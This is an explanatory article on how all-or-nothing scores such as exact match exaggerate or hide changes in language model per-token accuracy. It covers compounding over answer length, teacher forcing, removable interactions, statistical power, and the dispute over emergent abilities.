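# How all-or-nothing sequence metrics inflate apparent effects in model evaluations

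## How sequence scores work and what counts as an inflated effect

An all-or-nothing score gives a language model 1 for an answer in which every part is right and 0 for any other answer. For text, the usual version is exact match, which requires the output to equal a target string token for token. Researchers grade arithmetic, short factual answers and the recitation of memorised passages this way because the score is easy to compute and leaves little room for dispute. But a small improvement in how often a model gets single tokens right can raise the share of fully right answers a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the length of the answer and how accurate the model already was. This matters when somebody compares two scores, say for a model before and after safety training, and reads the gap as a measure of how much the model changed.

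### How a model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are chunks of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A decoding rule picks one token, the software appends it to the text, and the process repeats on the longer text until it reaches a stopping point.

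Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, often after discarding all but the top few dozen candidates. The choice between them can change whether a model passes an exact-match test. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, gave Meta's Llama 1 13B the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and compared its continuations with the book. The greedy continuation departed slightly from the original, so exact match scored it 0. When the model instead sampled from its top 40 tokens at each step, the chance of producing the exact passage was 0.1431, or about one in seven. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) reports a notable difference between greedy scores and the average over several samples on most of the benchmarks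 it covers, with greedy decoding usually scoring higher.

### One wrong digit

The sum of 41,362 and 23,145 is 64,507, but a model that fails to carry the 1 out of the tens column, a common mistake, answers 64,407. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked seven models from 2024 and 2025 to add pairs of numbers of up to 100 digits and graded the sums by exact match. Most of the mistakes came from a wrong carry in a borderline column or from misalignment, where the model adds the numbers as if one were shifted a few places left or right. Together, these two types account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors and 62.9% of GPT-5's.

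The table shows scores for the right answer and three wrong ones. Per-token accuracy is the share of tokens that are right, compared here position by position. Token edit distance is the number of tokens you must insert, delete or replace to turn the output into the target. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) adapted it from a standard measure for strings.

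| Output (target 64507) | Exact match | Per-token accuracy, one digit per token | Token edit distance, one digit per token | Per-token accuracy, up to three digits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64507 | 1 | 5 of 5 | 0 | 2 of 2 |
| 64407 (missed carry) | 0 | 4 of 5 | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| 664507 (first digit doubled) | 0 | 1 of 5 | 1 | 0 of 2 |
| 436765 (first number shifted one place) | 0 | 0 of 5 | 5 | 0 of 2 |

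Exact match gives all three wrong answers the same score. Edit distance separates the missed carry from the shifted number, and it also does this on real outputs. When Bie and colleagues plotted the edit distances of wrong sums with 40 to 80 digits, most models showed one cluster of near misses, largely carry errors, and another of answers far from the target, many of them misaligned. Under position-by-position accuracy, one extra digit at the front pushes every later digit out of place, so an answer that needs a single deletion scores 1 out of 5.

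The last column shows how much a per-token score depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so it splits the target into 645 and 07, and the missed carry makes one of the two tokens wrong. Google's Gemma 3 gives each digit its own token, so the same mistake makes one of five tokens wrong. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models and early Llama versions also split numbers into single digits, while newer Llama versions and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every number of one to three digits. The same mistake may therefore give a per-token accuracy of 80% in one model family and 50% in another.

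None of these scores measures the numerical size of an error. The outputs 64,407 and 64,508 are each one edit from the target, but the first is off by 100 and the second by 1. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that about 80% of Llama 3 8B's errors in adding four to eight numbers were in a single digit. That digit was often not the last one, so an error of one edit can be large in value.

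Whole-answer and partial scores also diverge outside arithmetic. *DAMASHA* (2025) describes a detector that marks the machine-written stretches of a mixed text. It scores about 0.98 token by token, but 0.45 when a stretch counts only if its boundaries are exactly right. The score is 0.82 when a stretch only has to overlap sufficiently with the true one. Most of the boundaries were off by only a few tokens.

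Log-probability adds information that the output alone does not contain. It is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, and for a whole answer the logarithms add up:

log P(answer) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L

where p₁ is the probability of the first correct token, p₂ that of the second given the first, and so on over L tokens. Suppose a model gives the digits of 64,507 the probabilities 0.98, 0.97, 0.45, 0.96 and 0.99, and gives a wrong 4 in third place a probability of 0.50. Greedy decoding picks the 4 and exact match is 0. The log-probability of the right answer is about −0.90 (in natural logarithms), which corresponds to a probability of 0.41. A second model might write the same wrong answer while giving the correct third digit a probability of only 0.01. Exact match, per-token accuracy and edit distance would all be the same as before, but the log-probability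 would be −4.71.

If the 0.45 rises to 0.52, enough to overtake the wrong digit, the log-probability rises by 0.14 and exact match goes from 0 to 1. The much larger difference between the two models, 3.8, left exact match at 0. However, EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* points out that longer answers tend to have lower log-probability sums, so a comparison between answers of different lengths favours the shorter one unless the evaluator corrects for length.

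### Teacher forcing and free-running generation

The probabilities in that example assumed that each digit followed the correct earlier digits. Scoring this way is called teacher forcing. The method comes from training, where the model receives the true answer up to a given point and learns to predict the next token, as *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) explains. In free-running generation, the model continues from its own output, including any mistakes. If it starts with the shifted answer's 4 instead of the correct 6, it will probably write the rest of the shifted number. Under teacher forcing, the evaluator supplies the 6, and the model may then get every later digit right.

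*SUIT* (2025), a paper on changing single facts in a trained model, gives the teacher-forced version of per-token accuracy as a formula. For a prompt x and a target y₁ … y_L,

per-token accuracy = (1/L) × (number of positions t at which y_t is the most probable token given x and y₁ … y_{t−1}).

Teacher forcing is appealing largely because it is fast. It scores a whole sequence in one pass through the model, while generation needs a pass for every new token. On 256 school mathematics problems, *PRISM* (2026) measured 8.9 seconds for teacher-forced scoring and 556.7 seconds for greedy generation on the same hardware, although the generated solutions were about twice as long as the reference ones.

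Teacher forcing can overstate how well a model would do unaided. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared teacher forcing with free-running generation on model editing, the practice of changing a stored fact without retraining the model. They edited Llama 3 8B with five methods and kept the questions, the answer length and the token-level score fixed. The score for one method, WISE, fell from 0.908 under teacher forcing to 0.765 in free-running generation. The score for another, GRACE, fell from 0.412 to 0.036 when task instructions preceded the question. A third, FT-M, scored 1.000 both ways when the question stood alone, which fits the explanation that scores drop in free-running generation because an early mistake leads to later ones, since FT-M made no first mistake.

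Exact match under greedy decoding is a special case because teacher forcing and free generation should agree on which answers are fully right, and differ only in the partial credit they give to the others. If every target token is the model's top choice given the correct tokens before it, greedy generation writes the first token correctly, so it has the right context for the second, and so on. Evaluation software relies on this agreement. The *Metrics* page of lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source tool, defines one form of exact match as 1 if every token of the correct answer was the top choice and 0 otherwise. The tool's *Concepts & Architecture* page explains that a single teacher-forced request returns both this score and the log-probability.

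Two things can break the agreement in practice. The first is numerical error. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), on compressing a text into a learned input vector, reports a case in which teacher-forced accuracy was perfect but greedy generation still diverged from the text. Two tokens were nearly tied, and the software added numbers in a different order in the two modes, which changed the choice of an early token and disrupted the output after it. The second is answer length. Teacher forcing stops at the target's length, whereas a model generating freely may continue past it. When Yang and colleagues had another language model judge the free-running answers of the FT-M edits, again with the question alone, success was 1.000 for answers cut at the target's length and 0.202 for answers that ran to their natural end. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something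 false.

### Scores for choices and for model components

Multiple-choice tests also have an all-or-nothing score, since the model gets the point only if it ranks the right option first. The Brier score is a graded alternative that measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. On a two-option question, raising the probability of the right option from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the all-or-nothing score from 0 to 1, but shrinks the squared gap for that option only from 0.26 to 0.24.

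Researchers who study a model's internals intervene on its components and need scores to measure the effects. Ablation removes a component's output or replaces it, for instance with zero or its average over a dataset. Activation patching replaces the component's activity with its activity from a run on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" as an example. A researcher saves a component's activity on the Louvre prompt, inserts it while the model processes the Colosseum prompt, and checks whether the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris. Heimersheim and Nanda favour measuring this shift with the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the correct token minus its raw score for an incorrect one, before conversion to probabilities. The logit difference registers a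 partial shift even when the top answer stays the same.

### Effects and inflated effects

An effect is a difference in score between two conditions, such as a small and a large model, an intact model and one with a component ablated, or a model before and after a safety measure. Suppose an ablation lowers per-token accuracy on five-digit sums from 95% to 90%, with one digit per token. If errors in different digits are independent, the chance of getting all five digits right is the per-token accuracy raised to the fifth power, so exact match falls from 77% to 59%.

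The 18-point drop is real, since the damaged model gets about 18 more sums wrong in every 100, and anyone who depends on the sums will notice. The effect is inflated only if a reader takes 18 points as the size of the change in the model's per-token behaviour, because the model still writes 90 of 100 digits correctly, down from 95. One could also fairly call this change a doubling of the error rate, from 5 digits in 100 to 10, but readers can't work that out from the exact-match scores unless they also know how long the answers were.

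Exact match can also understate an effect when scores are near 0% or 100%, where they can hardly move in one direction. Under the same assumption, a model that improves from 20% to 40% per digit gets twice as many digits right, but its exact match rises only from 0.03% to 1%. On a test of only 100 sums, both versions could easily score zero. Near 100%, a tenfold cut in digit errors, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, raises exact match by less than half a percentage point. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that floor effects of this kind helped to make some abilities of larger models seem to appear suddenly.

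Whether the per-token or the whole-answer change matters depends on the question. Somebody who wants to know how much a component contributes to a computation, or whether a larger model continues a trend, needs the per-token change or something close to it. Somebody who will use a model's sum to pay an invoice needs the whole-answer figure, because one wrong digit makes the sum wrong. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous scores for finding out which components matter, but they concede that accuracy is in some sense what people ultimately care about. Partial credit can also mislead, since a user who asks an edited model who somebody married needs the whole name, not half of it. When Yang and colleagues tested WISE edits with task instructions and free-running generation, they found a token-level score of 0.592, but the judging model accepted only 0.482 of the same answers.

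## The arithmetic of compounding

Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with the same probability p, whatever happens at the other tokens. A share p of its answers then start with a correct token. Among those, a share p also have a correct second token, which leaves p × p with both right, and so on to the end. For answers of L tokens, the exact-match score q is therefore

q = p^L

The table shows the effect of a fall in p from 0.99 to 0.95.

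| Answer length (tokens) | Exact match at p = 0.99 | Exact match at p = 0.95 | Fall in points | Average wrong tokens per answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 4 | 0.01 and 0.05 |
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 18 | 0.05 and 0.25 |
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 46 | 0.2 and 1 |
| 50 | 61% | 8% | 53 | 0.5 and 2.5 |
| 200 | 13% | below 0.01% | 13 | 2 and 10 |

The other columns follow from the last, which gives the average number of wrong tokens per answer. When answers average 0.2 wrong tokens, most contain none and pass, but when they average one, only a little over a third pass. This average is L(1 − p), so it rises linearly with the error rate. Schaeffer and colleagues derive the same expression as an approximation for token edit distance, which is somewhat higher in practice because it also counts extra and missing tokens.

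The fall is largest, at 54 points, for answers of about 40 tokens. It shrinks for longer answers because even the better model seldom gets through a very long one without a mistake. The size of the effect therefore depends partly on the answer length the evaluator chooses.

### Where the score stretches a change and where it flattens one

The slope of the curve gives the number of points by which exact match moves for each point of change in p, as long as the change is small:

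dq/dp = L·p^(L−1)

For 20-token answers, the slope of exact match against per-token accuracy p is 16.5 at p = 0.99, 7.5 at 0.95, 2.7 at 0.90 and 0.3 at 0.80. The slope equals 1 where p^19 = 1/20, which is at about p = 0.85. Exact match changes by more points than per-token accuracy above that value and by fewer below it. For answers of L tokens, the slope equals 1 at p = L^(−1/(L−1)), which is 0.67 for 5 tokens and 0.92 for 50. As answers get longer, the range in which exact match responds strongly narrows and moves closer to perfect accuracy.

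Equal increases in p produce unequal increases in exact match. If a model's per-token accuracy on 20-token answers rises from 0.50 to 1.00 in steps of ten points, its exact match goes from 0.0001% to 0.004%, 0.08%, 1.2%, 12% and 100%. The last step looks like a breakthrough, but nobody would notice the first on a test of ordinary size, because it takes the model from one right answer in a million to one in about 27,000.

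### Whether 0.99 to 0.95 is a small change

The fall in per-token accuracy from 0.99 to 0.95, treated so far as a small change that exact match enlarges, is also a fivefold rise in the error rate, from 1% to 5%. Exact match understates this relative increase. The share of 20-token answers with a mistake rises from 18% to 64%, a factor of 3.5. For 50-token answers the factor is only 2.3, because the share can't exceed 100%.

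Logarithms give a description that doesn't depend on length. Since log q = L·log p, the ratio of log q after the change to log q before it is

log q_after / log q_before = log 0.95 / log 0.99 ≈ 5.1

for any L, because L cancels. The 18-point fall at 5 tokens and the 53-point fall at 50 tokens both give 5.1.

The same ratio appears in the length an answer can reach before the model fails half the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this length for tasks with many steps, assuming that every step has the same independent chance p of success and that the model never corrects a mistake. The chance of success after t steps is then p^t, which drops to a share s at a length of ln(s)/ln(p). For s = 0.5, this length is about 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 13.5 at p = 0.95, again a factor of 5.1. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999, a gain of less than one percentage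 point, increases the length from 69 steps to 693. The paper concludes that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is, which is nearly the opposite of the complaint that exact match exaggerates progress.

"Four points", "five times the errors" and "46 points" all describe the same change in the same model, and we can't tell from the arithmetic which description is right. A report that gives only the four-point change may mislead someone who plans to run the model on long documents.

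### Two products that look alike

The formula p^L resembles the chain rule of probability, which always holds. Under the chain rule, the probability that a model samples an exact answer is the product of the answer's token probabilities, each conditioned on the tokens before it. This is also why the log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of its token log-probabilities. The rule doesn't assume that tokens are independent, because each factor already accounts for the earlier tokens. It also holds when the software samples from only the top 40 tokens, as long as the factors are the rescaled probabilities used in sampling. The 0.1431 that Cooper and colleagues report for the passage from *The Great Gatsby* is a probability of this kind.

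By contrast, p^L replaces L different factors with a single measured average. In the earlier example of 64,507, the probabilities of the five digits multiply to 0.41, which is the chance of sampling the right sum. Their average is 0.87, and 0.87 to the fifth power is 0.50. Within a single answer, p^L always errs by overestimating this chance, because unequal probabilities have a smaller product than equal ones with the same average.

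Under greedy decoding, chance doesn't affect whether any one answer is right, but it does affect which questions are in the test. The share of fully correct answers is still exactly the share with a correct first token, times the share of those that also have a correct second token, and so on to the last token. This product equals p^L if every share is p. In practice, that means all positions are equally accurate and errors at different positions are independent.

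Real models don't meet these conditions, as people who use the formula generally acknowledge. Schaeffer and colleagues call the independence assumption untrue and a constant error rate "empirically false", but keep the formula because its curves resemble the published ones. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) represents the error at each token as a vector that produces a wrong token once its length passes a threshold. If these vectors were independent and identically distributed, the simple power law would follow. But the vectors in a model's context may come from a limited set, in which case their errors can be correlated and build up faster than independent errors would. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested the independence assumption in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* and rejected it for all 19 combinations of model and task.

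### Uneven difficulty

Even if errors within each answer are independent, p^L gives the wrong exact-match rate when some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on half the questions and has a per-token accuracy of 0.90 on the other half, and every answer is 20 tokens long. Its average per-token accuracy is 0.95, so the formula predicts an exact-match rate of 36%. The actual rate is 56%, the average of 100% on the easy half and 12% (0.90^20) on the hard half. Inverting the formula at 56% would give a per-token accuracy of 97% instead of the actual 95%.

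The reason is a survivorship effect. The first token is right in 95% of all answers. By the last token, most of the answers still free of mistakes are to questions in the easy half, so 98.8% of them get that token right too. Accuracy among the answers without earlier mistakes therefore rises from the first token to the last, even though no question gets easier.

An average of 95% per token over 20-token answers is in fact compatible with almost any exact-match score:

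| How the errors fall | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Every answer has exactly one wrong token | 0% |
| Every answer has two hard tokens, each right half the time, and 18 that are always right | 25% |
| Every token has the same independent 95% chance of being right | 36% |
| Half the answers are always right, and the other half have a per-token accuracy of 90% | 56% |
| One answer in 20 is wrong at every token, and the others are perfect | 95% |

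When some tokens in an answer are harder than others, the score tends to fall below p^L, but when some questions are harder than others, it tends to rise above p^L. Most real tests have both kinds of variation, so one can't tell in advance whether p^L will be too high or too low.

*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) examines how hard tokens affect whether whole outputs can meet a promised level of reliability. If easy tokens alone cause more failures than that level allows, no improvement on the hard ones will be enough. For example, if a model makes one random slip per 10,000 easy tokens, about 10% of its 1,000-token outputs will contain a slip even when every hard decision is right.

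Uneven difficulty also changes the size of effects. Suppose the easy half stays perfect and a safety measure lowers per-token accuracy on the hard half from 0.98 to 0.90. Average per-token accuracy falls from 0.99 to 0.95, as in the first table, but exact match falls by 27 points (from 83% to 56%) instead of 46. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, also writes a benchmark score as a weighted average of an easy and a hard part, and adds that the total can stay flat and then rise suddenly if the easy part gets worse or stops improving while the hard part gets better.

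A more careful prediction multiplies the accuracies measured at each position instead of raising one average to a power. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Choices, Failed Sequences*, use this product as a reference for models that build answers of three to eight characters one character at a time, computing it separately for each model, subject and answer length. The product accounts for differences in accuracy between positions, but Lai and colleagues point out that any remaining gap between it and the actual exact-match score may come from differences in difficulty between questions as well as from errors that depend on one another. In the half-and-half example, the gap is 20 points even though no error influences another. A score above p^L is therefore weak evidence that a model recovers from its mistakes or makes them in clusters.

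### How length can imitate a specific effect

Suppose a researcher ablates a component and tests the model on naming capital cities, where answers are 3 tokens long, and reciting lines from a poem, where they are 30 tokens long. On both tasks, the ablation lowers per-token accuracy from 0.99 to 0.97, but exact match falls by 6 percentage points on the capitals and by 34 on the poems. The difference comes from answer length, so it is not evidence that the component specialises in recitation.

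Statisticians call this pattern, in which the effect of one factor (the ablation) depends on the level of another (the task), an interaction. Psychologists met the same difficulty decades ago. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined a memory experiment in which people recall items after 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions, and the share of correct responses drops more in one condition than in the other. The theory concerns the quality of the stored information, and nobody knows exactly how quality translates into correct responses, so the larger drop may not mean that people forget faster in that condition. Loftus drew four possible curves linking the two. The difference in forgetting remained under two of them, vanished under a third, and reversed under the fourth.

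Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) borrow an everyday example from Loftus in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*. On a 100 km drive, the same 10 km/h increase in speed saves 30 minutes if the driver was going 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if the driver was going 60 km/h.

An interaction is removable if some rescaling that preserves the order of the scores makes it disappear. For the ablation, such a rescaling follows from the formula. Taking logarithms of q = p^L twice, with a change of sign in between because log q is negative, gives

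ln(−ln q) = ln L + ln(−ln p)

Length is now a separate term that the ablation doesn't touch.

| Answer length | Exact match before | Exact match after | Fall in points | ln(−ln q) before | ln(−ln q) after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 97% | 91% | 6 | −3.50 | −2.39 | 1.11 |
| 30 tokens | 74% | 40% | 34 | −1.20 | −0.09 | 1.11 |

On the new scale, the ablation has the same effect on both tasks. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but the warning against treating a difference in slopes as a true interaction applies even without that assumption. Garcia Marques et al. (2014), in a later discussion of Loftus's distinction, write that such a difference may come from a nonlinear relationship between the quantity of interest and its indicator, without any true interaction.

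Crossover interactions are safer. If an ablation lowers the score on one task and raises it on another, the effects have opposite signs on every order-preserving rescaling, so no such rescaling can make them equal. Loftus also counts it as a crossover when two conditions swap places, but that kind isn't safe when answer lengths differ. Suppose per-token accuracy falls from 0.999 to 0.98 on a 30-token task and from 0.98 to 0.96 on a 3-token task. Exact match then falls from 97% to 55% on the long task and from 94% to 88% on the short one, so the tasks swap places even though per-token accuracy is higher on the long task both before and after. Loftus assumes that a single curve relates the underlying quantity to the score, but here each answer length has its own curve.

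Few published interactions pass the crossover test. Wagenmakers and colleagues found 66 significant two-by-two interactions in a year of articles in *Psychology and Aging*, and only four were clearly impossible to remove. They also showed hypothetical results to 100 students and academics, mostly psychologists, and only four recognised the removable interaction as removable. Many of the published cases were borderline, with an effect in one condition and apparently none in the other. These cases deserve suspicion when scores in the condition with no apparent effect are near the floor or ceiling, where a test has little power to detect a change.

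Wagenmakers and colleagues doubt that researchers can solve the problem just by measuring on the proper scale. They argue that there may be no single proper scale, since even a good model of a mental process rests on neural processes with scales of their own. The same holds for language models, where token probabilities come from logits and logits from earlier activity. A reviewer said that it is useful to know that older people forget more over a week, whatever the scale. They agreed, and objected only to extending the conclusion to the underlying process. Similarly, the ablated model does lose more poems than capitals, but it doesn't follow that the component does more for poems.

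Matching groups on their starting score, a remedy from psychology, isn't enough for exact match if the answer lengths differ. A 3-token task with a per-token accuracy of 0.904 and a 30-token task with 0.99 both score 74%, but a two-point fall in per-token accuracy lowers the first score by about 5 points and the second by about 34. Tasks with equal answer lengths and similar starting scores make a fairer comparison.

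### Points and statistical evidence

The strength of the evidence for a difference depends on its size relative to its standard error, the typical size of the random variation in it. A change of scale stretches both, so a fall of 46 points on one scale is not necessarily better established than a fall of 4 on another.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers of 20 tokens before a change and another 100 after it, with independent errors and a per-token accuracy that falls from 0.99 to 0.95. The exact-match difference is 46 points, with a standard error of 6.2 points. The per-token difference is only 4 points, but it is measured over 2,000 tokens in each condition and has a standard error of 0.54 points. Both differences are about 7.5 standard errors, so the evidence for a change is equally strong.

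At lower accuracies, the per-token score is far more informative than exact match. If per-token accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.60, the per-token scores on the same 100 answers differ by 6.4 standard errors, but almost certainly no answer is fully correct in either condition. This is partly a matter of resolution. As Schaeffer and colleagues note, a per-token error rate over N answers of L tokens can change in steps of 1/(NL), or 0.05 percentage points here, while exact match changes in steps of a whole percentage point. A result of 0 out of 100 in both conditions is therefore no evidence that the model stayed the same.

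Errors within an answer tend to occur together, so 2,000 tokens can carry much less information than 2,000 independent observations. A per-token calculation that ignores this gives a standard error that is too small. Lai and colleagues address the problem by resampling whole answers when they estimate uncertainty, which keeps each answer's errors together. Whole answers can also be correlated, as Hou and colleagues found within batches of ten problems that shared a prompt. On their hardest case, multiplying strings of quantum operators, the variance between batches was about five times what independent answers would give, so 100 problems carried about as much information as 20 independent ones.

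When the same questions are used before and after a change, the strength of the evidence also depends on how many answers switched between right and wrong. In one test by Lai and colleagues, Qwen3-8B got 28 of 128 items right when it chose a complete answer from a list and 37 when it filled in the answer field by field. This gain of 7 percentage points came from 31 items that went from wrong to right and 22 that went from right to wrong. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 27% of the time. If nine items had improved and none had gotten worse, the gain would be the same, but a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time.

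## Scoring the same outputs in different ways: the emergent-abilities dispute

The best-known argument over all-or-nothing scores is about abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew. The models date from 2020 to 2022 and include OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA and PaLM. Sceptics used a different score to regrade answers that such models had already given, so only the measurement changed.

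### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

Developers scale up a model by giving it more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and more compute (the arithmetic done in training). As they do, the model's cross-entropy loss usually falls along a smooth curve that researchers can extrapolate. This loss is the average of −log p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

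Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of tasks on which performance did not improve steadily with model size. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On a graph, the score stays near chance up to some model size and then rises well above chance. In a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA until it reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

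Such a rise could be hard to foresee. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test called Word in Context, and GPT-3's developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be to blame. PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had proposed.

The arithmetic and transliteration tasks came from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tests. In 2022, Srivastava and many others rated its tasks by "breakthroughness", meaning how abruptly the score rose with model size. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), reports that the abrupt leaps disappeared when Srivastava and colleagues used smoother scores that gave partial credit.

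Wei and colleagues also warned that exact match on long answers may make many small improvements look like emergence. A case that Berti and colleagues take from earlier work by Ganguli and others illustrates this. The last column gives the per-token equivalent, the constant per-token accuracy that would produce the exact-match score on three-digit answers if errors were independent.

| GPT-3 size (parameters) | Exact match, three-digit addition | Per-token equivalent |
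|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

Exact match rises by about 6 points per doubling of model size between the first two models and about 19 between the last two, which looks like an acceleration. The per-token equivalent rises by about 19 points per doubling at first and then by about 13. The pattern is the same for four-digit answers.

However, Wei and colleagues didn't think the score explained everything. They measured cross-entropy loss on six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA seemed to improve suddenly. On all six, the loss was already falling among models that still scored near chance, so the usual scores had hidden real progress. But on the three tasks that required a written answer, the loss curve also bent at the model size where the usual score rose sharply, and they couldn't predict from the curve where the bend would come.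 They also found jumps on multiple-choice tasks, which don't require a long string of correct tokens. On three written tasks, the jump remained under every score BIG-Bench supplied, including some that give partial credit.

### The mirage argument

Schaeffer and colleagues distinguished two claims in the word "emergent", that an ability changes sharply as models grow and that the size at which this happens can't be predicted. They argued that a family of models could appear to show both while improving smoothly, for three reasons. The score may distort the per-token error rate, the test may have too few questions to detect small models' rare successes, and there may be too few large models to show how the curve rises.

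Their model of the first reason starts from a power law for the loss per token. For a model with N parameters,

loss(N) = (N/c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α is negative, so the loss shrinks as N grows. Since the loss is −log p, the probability of a correct token is

p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

Exact match for L tokens is again p^L if errors are independent:

exact match ≈ exp(−L·(N/c)^α)

Token edit distance is again roughly L(1 − p). The paper uses a power law only as an illustration and stresses that its argument doesn't depend on one.

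The table works through the formulas with c set to 1 billion and α to −0.5, values chosen only to make the pattern visible.

| Parameters | Loss per token | Per-token probability | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 20 tokens | Edit distance, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.00 | 37% | 0.7% | below 0.01% | 12.6 |
| 10 billion | 0.32 | 73% | 21% | 0.2% | 5.4 |
| 100 billion | 0.10 | 90% | 61% | 14% | 1.9 |
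| 1 trillion | 0.03 | 97% | 85% | 53% | 0.6 |

On 20-token answers, the first tenfold increase in size barely raises exact match, while the next two raise it by 13 and 40 points. Edit distance improves with every increase, and most with the first. Someone who saw only the first two models' exact-match scores would probably conclude that the ability was absent, although every row follows the same formula.

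For multiple choice, the argument relies on a threshold instead of a product. If the right option becomes the most probable on many questions at about the same model size, the average score jumps, even though the right option's probability has been rising steadily.

### GPT-3's arithmetic graded twice

To test the argument, Schaeffer and colleagues collected new answers from the four GPT-3 models then publicly available, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two two-digit numbers or added two four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. On answers four or five digits long, accuracy showed the familiar jump, while token edit distance, computed on the same answers, improved steadily with model size. As answers got longer, accuracy fell geometrically and edit distance grew almost in proportion to length, roughly as the formulas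 predict.

They then generated more test questions to measure very low success rates. All four models did better than chance on both tasks. The smaller models could therefore do the arithmetic occasionally, but earlier tests had been too small to detect this.

In their survey, Berti and colleagues question this evidence. They note that the edit-distance curves are irregular and that no error bounds or statistical tests support the claim that the data match the model. They also object to the paper's use of a logarithmic accuracy axis for the larger tests, which makes the curves look smooth even though scores rise from below 10% to nearly 100% by the largest model. They suggest that this rise may still be a significant jump.

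That objection holds for anyone who needs correct products, but the larger tests successfully answer a different one, that smaller models lacked the ability entirely. A more serious weakness is that there are only four models. The largest is 26 times the size of the next one, and no choice of score can show whether performance rose gradually or all at once in that gap. The edit-distance result shows that the 175-billion-parameter model isn't wildly out of line with the other three, but this doesn't establish a smooth curve.

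Much larger collections of models give some support to the idea that sparse sampling matters. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang (2025) of two snapshots of a public leaderboard, one with 1,186 models and the other with 4,569, covering twelve benchmarks in total. No benchmark showed a sharp transition with model size, although some curves dipped or flattened. However, the analysis pools models with different training data, and if each family jumped at a different size, the average across families would still look gradual.

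### BIG-Bench, LaMDA and image models

Most of the other models with reported jumps were not open to the public in 2023, so Schaeffer and colleagues turned to published BIG-Bench results. If the jumps came from the models, they reasoned, they should show up under every reasonable score, and if they came from the scores, they should cluster under a few. They first looked for candidates with a formula from the BIG-Bench authors:

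emergence score = ±(highest result − lowest result) / √(median of the squared changes between neighbouring model sizes)

The sign is positive when the best result comes from a larger model than the worst. A high value means the total rise is large compared with a typical step. By this measure, at most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench showed possible emergence.

The emergence score depends as much on how flat performance is before the jump as on the jump itself. In an example from Berti and colleagues, four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total rise is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5. If five models instead scored 5%, 5.5%, 6%, 6.5% and 90%, the rise would be the same, but the median step would be 0.5 and the emergence score 170. According to the survey, Schaeffer and colleagues required a score above 100, a threshold the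 survey describes as too strict.

The paper's other count doesn't depend on that threshold, because it uses a list of tasks that Wei had marked by hand as emergent. These cases fell under only 4 of the 39 metrics, and two of those, exact match and the all-or-nothing grade for multiple-choice questions, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. This is good evidence that reported jumps cluster under all-or-nothing scores, but interpreting the 92% requires knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use these two metrics. If most tasks use one of them as their main score, most jumps would fall under them even if the choice of score had no influence. The paper partly addresses this by pointing out that BIG-Bench often grades a task in several ways, and that the jumps don't appear under the other metrics.

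Chance may also have produced some of the jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, so a few combinations could look abrupt through noise alone. They put the number of combinations at about a million, but these figures multiply to about 88,000.

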